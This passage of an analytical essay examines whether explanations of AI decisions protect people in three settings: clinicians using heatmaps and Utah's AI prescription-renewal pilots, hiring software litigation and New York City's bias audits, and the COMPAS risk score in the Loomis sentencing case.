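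The FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. There is also a practical argument for the distinction, since a doctor can compare a potassium level of 4.0 with a guideline, but a radiologist cannot check an X-ray pixel by pixel. Even with FDA oversight, clinicians still need to check each result, and developers often offer saliency maps (heatmaps) to help them.

### Testing heatmaps on 457 clinicians

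In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who completed an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. They read case information for patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

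The researchers gave each clinician nine cases. The first two came without AI, to measure the clinician's unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and three used one the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

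The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The biased models' heatmaps were meant to reveal the bias. They highlighted features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia.

| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
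|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and heatmaps did not reliably prevent this harm. Heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy by about two points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

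Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the heatmaps were obviously irrelevant and ignore the predictions. To explain the failure, she told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Here, clinicians had to notice that the coloured area was bone, work out that the model was using it as a sign of age, and reject the prediction.

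An online survey lacks the pressures of a ward and its safeguards, such as colleagues and further tests. The participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. The experiment also did not test the kind of explanation the FDA recommends. A plain statement that "this model gives extra weight to age" might have worked better than a heatmap highlighting bone. Still, the result weakens the assumption that showing clinicians the basis for a prediction is enough for them to catch its errors. That assumption also matters for the human oversight duties in the EU AI Act.

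### Later evidence

A second experiment also found this harm and tested a different remedy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine states to treat similar patients. When the AI was wrong, seeing its predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. For 134 of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message leaving the decision to them.

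Hiding the software's wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without treatment they needed, especially those clinicians who had not used AI at work before. The clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Jabbour and colleagues warn that too little treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than too much.

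Explanations have also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, about 16% of those they examined, as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people found counterfactual images more understandable and trustworthy than two kinds of attribution map. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust in an explanation does not imply more accurate diagnosis.

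Some studies find that explanations improve accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will look helpful. The study can't show whether explanations also help people reject bad advice, which is what the duty to check depends on.

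### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

A heatmap can mislead even when the model's prediction is right. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with the areas that radiologists had marked as showing disease. They measured how much each heatmap overlapped the marked area and whether its hottest point fell inside that area. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how well people do at the task.

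All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's internal signals to find the regions that most raised the network's score, was generally the best. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, where a busy clinician might most want help finding the right spot.

When the match is poor, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, or it may have relied on the right part and the heatmap method misrepresented this. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which. Even a heatmap that matches closely may be plausible to a radiologist without being faithful to the model. If a model detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the label.

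### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued more broadly, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that current methods cannot reassure a clinician that an individual prediction is right. The explanation may not be faithful to the model. Even if it is, the clinician still has to guess which feature of the highlighted area the model used, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves. They therefore wanted developers and hospitals to focus on validating models thoroughly by testing them on varied groups of patients, including patients from places that did not supply the training data. They still considered explanations useful for finding faults in models and auditing them.

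The *JAMA* experiment supports them. Suppose a model is right for 96% of patients under 80 and 60% of those aged 80 or over. If 950 of 1,000 patients are under 80, its overall accuracy is still 94.2%. Reporting the results by age group would reveal the lower accuracy for older patients. With heatmaps alone, each clinician would have to notice it from individual cases.

Explanations can help find problems that validation misses. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. This would help the model on test data from the same hospital, where priests visit the dying, but the model could fail badly in a hospital where they visit everyone. The article also cites researchers who used saliency maps and other methods to examine models that detected COVID-19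 from chest X-rays, and found that the models relied partly on irrelevant features, such as text markers on the images.

But the people who found these faults were researchers with time to study many cases. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends that developers do this systematically, by comparing the inputs that contributed most to a model's correct predictions with those that contributed most to its mistakes. A clinician with one patient and one heatmap cannot make that comparison. Finding errors is therefore a good reason to explain models to developers and auditors, as Ghassemi and colleagues accept, but a weaker reason to explain each prediction to a clinician.

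A second strong objection to relying on validation alone is that clinicians are responsible for the orders they sign, and a model's average accuracy does not tell them when to depart from its advice. But clinicians most need to know what the software did not take into account, such as an allergy mentioned that morning. The FDA asks that software list its inputs and flag missing values, which meets this need better than a heatmap does.

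Consent raises a different problem, because a patient has to choose between treatments as well as receive a correct diagnosis. If software ranks cancer drugs by how long patients survive, a patient who cares more about avoiding nausea needs to know that the ranking does not account for it. The doctor can explain this only if the developer has disclosed what the software is designed to optimize and what evidence it uses. The doctor does not need an attribution for the individual result. Together, the replies support disclosing a model's purpose, inputs and evidence to clinicians, but they give little reason to rely on heatmaps as a safeguard for individual decisions.

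### Utah phases out the physician's review

All these arguments depend on a clinician looking at the advice before anyone acts on it. In 2026 Utah began testing prescribing without that step. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can give companies temporary relief from state rules, and its first prescribing agreement, with Doctronic, was to run for 12 months (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

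Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It asks patients about their health and other medicines and looks for warning signs and drug interactions. It passes any problem to a clinician and otherwise sends the renewal to a pharmacy, as the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, physicians check about 10% of prescriptions, chosen at random. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a stage between these two, in which physicians review the next 1,000 patients' cases after renewal.

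The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, saying it had learned of the programme only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians objected to the later phases because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The software referred the remaining 28% to a clinician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly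 cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more.

These figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. They measure agreement, but the Michigan experiments show that clinicians can agree with software because it influenced them. A stronger test would have physicians decide before they see the recommendation.

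Taken at face value, the figures mean that both physicians would withhold approval from 3% of the recommended renewals, or about 30 in every 1,000. A random 10% check would include about three of these, and the other 27 would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. Many might be harmless, since the physicians may only have wanted more information. The check could still reveal a problem with the software, but it would not protect most of the patients affected.

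In October, Utah approved three more pilots, for refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's acne software can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

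Software that prescribes without a clinician would not qualify for the FDA exemption, because it replaces a professional's judgement. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The main safeguards are therefore in Utah's agreements. In a similar pilot with the company Legion, the software must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. The Utah Department of Commerce says that this agreement does not waive liability if a patient is harmed. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not enable a physician to stop a particular mistake.

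Once reviewers see only a sample, the duty to check becomes a duty to monitor the system. This is closer to the continuing validation Ghassemi and colleagues wanted than to the independent review Congress intended. Reviewers need a record of what each patient said, which data the software used and which rule it applied to recognise a recurring fault. A pharmacist may still catch a drug interaction before dispensing, but might not see the answers the patient gave the software. The patient knows whether those answers are right, and could correct a line such as "You told us you have started no new medicines since March".

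## Hiring software: Workday, Eightfold and the New York bias audit

Job applicants in the United States usually cannot see what hiring software recorded about them, so they cannot correct it the way patients can when they see what prescribing software recorded. Employers generally do not have to give a reason for a rejection unless a report from an outside company counted against the applicant, and the disclosures in Colorado's new act do not begin until 2027.

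Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate acts cover age and disability. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately kept out Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The company could have told each person exactly why it had rejected them, such as for lacking a diploma, and still have lost the case.

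Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three questions a court works through.

| Question | Who must prove it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular practice cause a disparate impact? | Applicant | Selection rates for each group |
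| Is the practice job related and consistent with business necessity? | Employer | A link between scores and performance at work |
| Did the employer refuse an equally effective practice with less impact? | Applicant | Results of other practices on similar applicants |

The reason for one person's rejection settles none of these questions.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The guidelines' best-known test, the four-fifths rule, divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. It generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose screening software passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

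$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{40/100}{60/100}\approx 0.67$$

The software would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.8.

The four-fifths rule is a rough guide because it ignores how many people applied. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's pass rate is 0.67 times the men's, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the rule, yet chance is almost certainly not the cause. The guidelines therefore allow statistical tests to count as well.

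Now suppose the software rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months in their recent work history, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women have one. Every rejected applicant could get the explanation "gap in employment", which would be faithful but would not reveal the disparity. A counterfactual that changed a rejected woman's recorded sex would not reveal it either, because the rule does not use sex and her result would stay the same. A counterfactual could expose software that treats people differently by race, as with Huang and Grote's invented applicant Kenji, who would have got his interview if he were white. Here the software applies the same rule to everyone, and the disparity arises because more women than men have gaps.

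Even all 100 rejection letters would not be enough to work out the selection rates, which depend on everyone who applied, including the people who passed. The letters would show that 60 women and 40 men were rejected. But if 300 women and 100 men had applied, the software would have passed 80% of the women and 60% of the men, so the men would have reason to complain, not the women.

### Showing that a test fits the job

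Software with a low impact ratio can still be lawful if the employer shows that it is job related. Under the guidelines, the employer can do this by showing any of three kinds of validity. Criterion-related validity means that scores are statistically linked to performance at work. Content validity means that the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as patience, that the job has been shown to need.

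Explanation software does not supply this proof. A SHAP chart can show that a gap in employment was why someone was refused an interview, but not whether people with gaps do the job worse. Suppose the employer had hired 100 people with gaps and 100 without before it adopted the rule, and managers later rated 69 of the first group and 70 of the second as good. The rule would exclude many more women for almost no benefit. If the figures were 50 and 80, the employer would have a serious defence. The comparison has to use earlier hires, because an employer that rejects everyone with a gap can't learn how they would have performed, just as lenders never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid.

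An explanation of the whole model can still help by exposing a factor with no believable link to the work. In 2018 the news site Quartz reported that an audit of a CV-screening tool had found the two strongest predictors of success were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. A prospective buyer would want to know that, but a rejected applicant would have had no way to find out.

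### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software handles job applications for many large employers. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer turned him down. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the case is the first to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software.

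Workday is not the employer, so Mobley had to show that he could sue it. In 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let him argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent because they allegedly delegate screening to it. He could then pursue disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward for a much larger group. Mobley had proposed including everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 and been denied an "employment recommendation" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). The judge said the critical issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. In her view, evidence common to the whole group could settle that, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to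 Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The claim can therefore proceed without an explanation of any individual rejection. The decision is preliminary, and Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different to judge together.

Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Judge Lin did not. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

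Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with additions to the lawsuit. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed even though the applicants live and seek work elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be held liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not first have to prove that an employer broke the law. The judge threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was an employer that had used the tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either one.

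The judge also let another applicant, Jill Hughes, proceed with a disability claim. She alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that fits treatment and recovery. If Workday's software does this, an explanation such as "seven-month gap in 2023" would be accurate without mentioning illness. Hughes would still need to show that the software screened out people with disabilities more often than others, or screened her out because of her disability.

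These rulings decide which allegations the plaintiffs may try to prove, and none finds that Workday's software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not traits such as race or age, and that it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Ignoring race and age answers a charge of deliberate discrimination, but a rule can still have a disparate impact, as the rule about employment gaps can even though it ignores sex. The tests are a better answer to a disparate impact claim, if their results show no such harm.

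### The federal government changes sides

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley (Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026), but it no longer pursues such cases itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as they could, and the EEOC then decided to stop investigating it. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected to its later enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain "inherent biases" (Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

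On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they push employers to decide by race to keep their numbers even across racial groups. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. Under the opinion, disparate impact is only a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

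The opinion would make all three of the court's questions easier for employers:

| Question | Under the 1978 guidelines | Under the 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer looks for the part of its process that causes the disparity | The applicant must prove that a specific practice caused it |
| Job-relatedness | A validity study, with 19 to 34 "essential" items to document | Presumed, unless the practice is irrational or arbitrary |
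| Alternatives | The employer looks for them as part of its study | The applicant must prove that one works equally well, including on cost |

The presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related. In 1991 Congress deliberately overrode a Supreme Court decision that had put the burden of persuasion on applicants. Still, employers do face pressure, as New Haven shows, and many small firms would struggle with a 34-item study.

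The demand for a specific cause is also hard to meet when a model is opaque. If software combines hundreds of inputs, an applicant may be unable to say which one produced the disparity. Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Whether a machine learning model qualifies may depend on the explanation tools available. An employer could argue that SHAP separates the inputs, and an applicant could reply that the share SHAP assigns to each input depends on the baseline.

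Under the opinion's interpretation of job-relatedness, explanations would matter more than they do now. An employer would need only a plausible reason for using a factor, so a plaintiff would win mainly by finding a factor with no plausible reason behind it, such as being named Jared. To find one, someone outside the company would have to see which factors the model uses.

The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable under Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that employers also still face private lawsuits and state laws. The opinion expressly does not address age claims, so it does little to help Workday against applicants over 40.

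Other agencies have begun to follow it. In July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules but kept the requirement that tests be job related. By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But two weeks after the opinion called the guidelines unlawful, the White House's regulatory office had renewed their record-keeping requirements until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex.

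Nobody can calculate a selection rate without those records. The government will have less data of its own because in December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the reports on workers' race and sex that it had required from companies since 1966, as Hsu reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

### Is a match score a consumer report?

A second lawsuit, against Eightfold, comes closer to demanding an explanation. Eightfold sells software that helps employers such as Microsoft and PayPal rank applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that the company gathers information about applicants from outside sources, including social media profiles, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked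 applicants before a person reads their applications. Eightfold told Reuters in January 2026 that it uses data that applicants choose to share or its customers provide, and does not scrape social media.

The two women argue, without claiming discrimination, that the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the law behind the second explanation that US lenders must give. The act's broad definition of such a report covers information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that is used to help decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others. Kistler and Bhaumik point out that one of Congress's concerns when it passed the act in 1970 was that computers would reduce people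 to "impersonal 'blips'".

The applicants also rely on 2024 guidance from the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator. Under that guidance, a company that scores workers for employers may be covered by the statute if it uses data from elsewhere, such as public sources or other employers. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit denials, so the applicants have to rest their case on the statute itself.

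The case began in a California state court and was in federal court by April 2026, when Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) summarised it. The claims are untested allegations, and Eightfold has reasonable arguments against them. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests a court might find that Eightfold does not assemble information to supply reports to others, or might apply an exemption for a company's own dealings with the person. The source of the data therefore matters a great deal, because software that only compares a CV with a job description looks more like the employer's own tool, while a profile built from outside sources looks more like a background check.

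### What Eightfold would have to produce

If the applicants win, an employer would have to tell people about the report and get their permission before ordering it. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer would have to send them a copy and a summary of their rights, then wait a reasonable time. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) adds that the employer must send another notice after the rejection, and that the agency must get employers to certify that they comply. The applicant could dispute an error, and the agency would normally have 30 days to investigate.

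The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) would not require a SHAP chart or any other list of key factors for an applicant's match score, because it requires such a list only for credit scores, which predict how people will repay. The act even lets an agency leave scores and predictions out of the file it gives to someone who asks for it. The applicant's best chance of seeing the score is in the copy of the report that the employer must send before rejecting them.

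An explanation tool would need to keep the report as the employer saw it, along with each recorded fact and its source. It would also have to let staff correct a fact and run the score again. Suppose an applicant has a score of 2 and her profile says that she left university without a degree, but the source is a page about someone with the same name. When staff add her degree and rerun the score, it rises to 4. The mistake can be found in the recorded data, as with the loan applicant's mistyped income.

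Inferences are harder to dispute than facts such as a degree, which an applicant can prove. According to Akin Gump, the complaint alleges that the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert", and an applicant has no document to prove that she is a team player. The tool would have to show which facts led to the label so that she could at least challenge those. She would have no right to a better prediction from correct facts or to know how other groups of applicants fared.

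### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess, but the law doesn't require it to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected.

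The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Combinations matter because a tool can select men and women at similar rates overall, and each ethnic group at similar rates, while selecting few women from one of those groups. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

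That median can hide what happens at the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Top 20 scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published ratio would be 0.92, although men are three times as likely to get an interview.

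The audit does not cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case, and it does not test whether the tool predicts performance. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool, but plaintiffs could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit against the employer.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. The city's rules define that phrase so narrowly that a tool can fall outside it if its score counts for slightly less than the recruiter's opinion. Nearly all of the audits found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools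 may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it was used.

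### Explanations from an opponent

An employer that fears a lawsuit has little reason to give the explanation that would help the applicant most. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is normal when the law requires an explanation. Unlike a developer using LIME to find faults, a company explaining a decision to someone who may sue wants the decision to look sound.

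Bordt and colleagues' argument depends on the disagreement problem. The company chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data, so it can pick an explanation that suits it without saying anything false. A recipient who cannot see the model cannot show that another explanation would have been fairer. The company could also deceive deliberately, since researchers have shown that a biased model can be made to produce attributions that hide the bias. Bordt and colleagues add that a recipient with enough access to check the explanation could examine the model itself and would not need the explanation.

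I find it hard to see how a rejected applicant could answer this alone, but the argument is weaker where the law limits the company's choices. US credit rules accept only a few ways to choose the reasons in a denial letter, and a published scorecard like SCHUFA's leaves almost nothing to choose. Hiring law has no equivalent of either. An opponent's explanation can also be useful when it admits something. If an employer tells Hughes that a gap in her work history counted against her, she can probably believe it, because the employer gains nothing by saying so. She has much less reason to trust a statement that her health played no part.

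### What an auditor with access can do

Bordt and colleagues' last point suggests a better remedy than more explanations, which is to let an independent examiner test the model on real applicants. For the employer that rejects people with gaps in their work history, the examiner could calculate selection rates at the actual cut-off, remove the rule and run the software again. The examiner could also try a replacement, such as a short test of the skills the job needs. Suppose the employer hires some people under each rule and compares their later performance:

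| Screening rule | Men passed, of 100 | Women passed, of 100 | Impact ratio | Hires later rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap over six months | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 70% |
| Skills test | 52 | 48 | 0.92 | 71% |

These results help answer all three of the court's questions. They identify the practice that causes the disparity, cast doubt on its value to the employer and point to an alternative. If the skills test costs no more, they might even satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel. The examiner needs genuine and complete records, but does not have to trust the employer's or vendor's account of how the model works.

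Access alone does not guarantee a good audit. Under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, who can meet the legal requirement with a table of ratios. Some applicants decline to state their race or sex, and the missing answers can distort the rates. An audit also gives individuals no remedy in their own cases. Software with a perfect impact ratio could still reject the applicant whose profile wrongly says she has no degree, and she would need the access and dispute rights that Kistler and Bhaumik are seeking.

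A court can order a company to hand over data that it would never publish, so a lawsuit like Mobley's may produce the most thorough examination. But such lawsuits are slow. Mobley sued in 2023, and in the summer of 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which claims he could bring.

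## A prison sentence and a secret risk score

A defendant awaiting sentence has much less time to challenge a risk score than the three years Mobley's lawyers have had to look for evidence about Workday's software. The company that sells the score may also refuse to reveal how it works. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) allows judges to consider such scores anyway, within limits.

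### Eric Loomis's scores

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report officials prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on their risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

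The same report included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in setting the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued on three grounds that using the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

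| Loomis's claim | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy, because the formula was secret | He could see the scores, check his recorded answers and offer evidence against the result |
| The score described a group, not him | A judge may use it as one factor among several |
| COMPAS took gender into account | This made the scores more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on gender |

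The first answer is the least convincing. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected an error in that list, but he couldn't find out how much the arrests had raised his score or whether a correction would have lowered it.

Secrecy also kept anyone in court from settling the claim about gender. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same gender. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

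### What the court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the deciding factor on supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

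These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone is too dangerous for supervision will usually send them to prison. In this case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court upheld the sentence.

The court also required any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to list the limits on their use and five cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
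- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
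- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The developer has made the last point himself, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

These cautions describe the tool's purpose and the evidence behind it, as does the information the FDA wants clinicians to have. They are useful, but they don't show a judge how to adjust a score. A judge who learns that studies have raised questions about race still cannot tell whether a Black defendant's score of eight should count as a seven, a five or an eight. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the decision failed to protect due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

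### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both complicated models and secret ones, but complexity and secrecy need different remedies. COMPAS is secret but may not be very complicated. Its maker has said that the risk score uses only six inputs, although the full questionnaire has more than 130 items.

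Post-hoc explanation can help only with a model's complexity, not with its secrecy. SHAP and LIME have to run the model, and Loomis had no access to the software. Northpointe could have run them for him, but then it would have chosen the method and the baseline, the problem Bordt and colleagues described in hiring.

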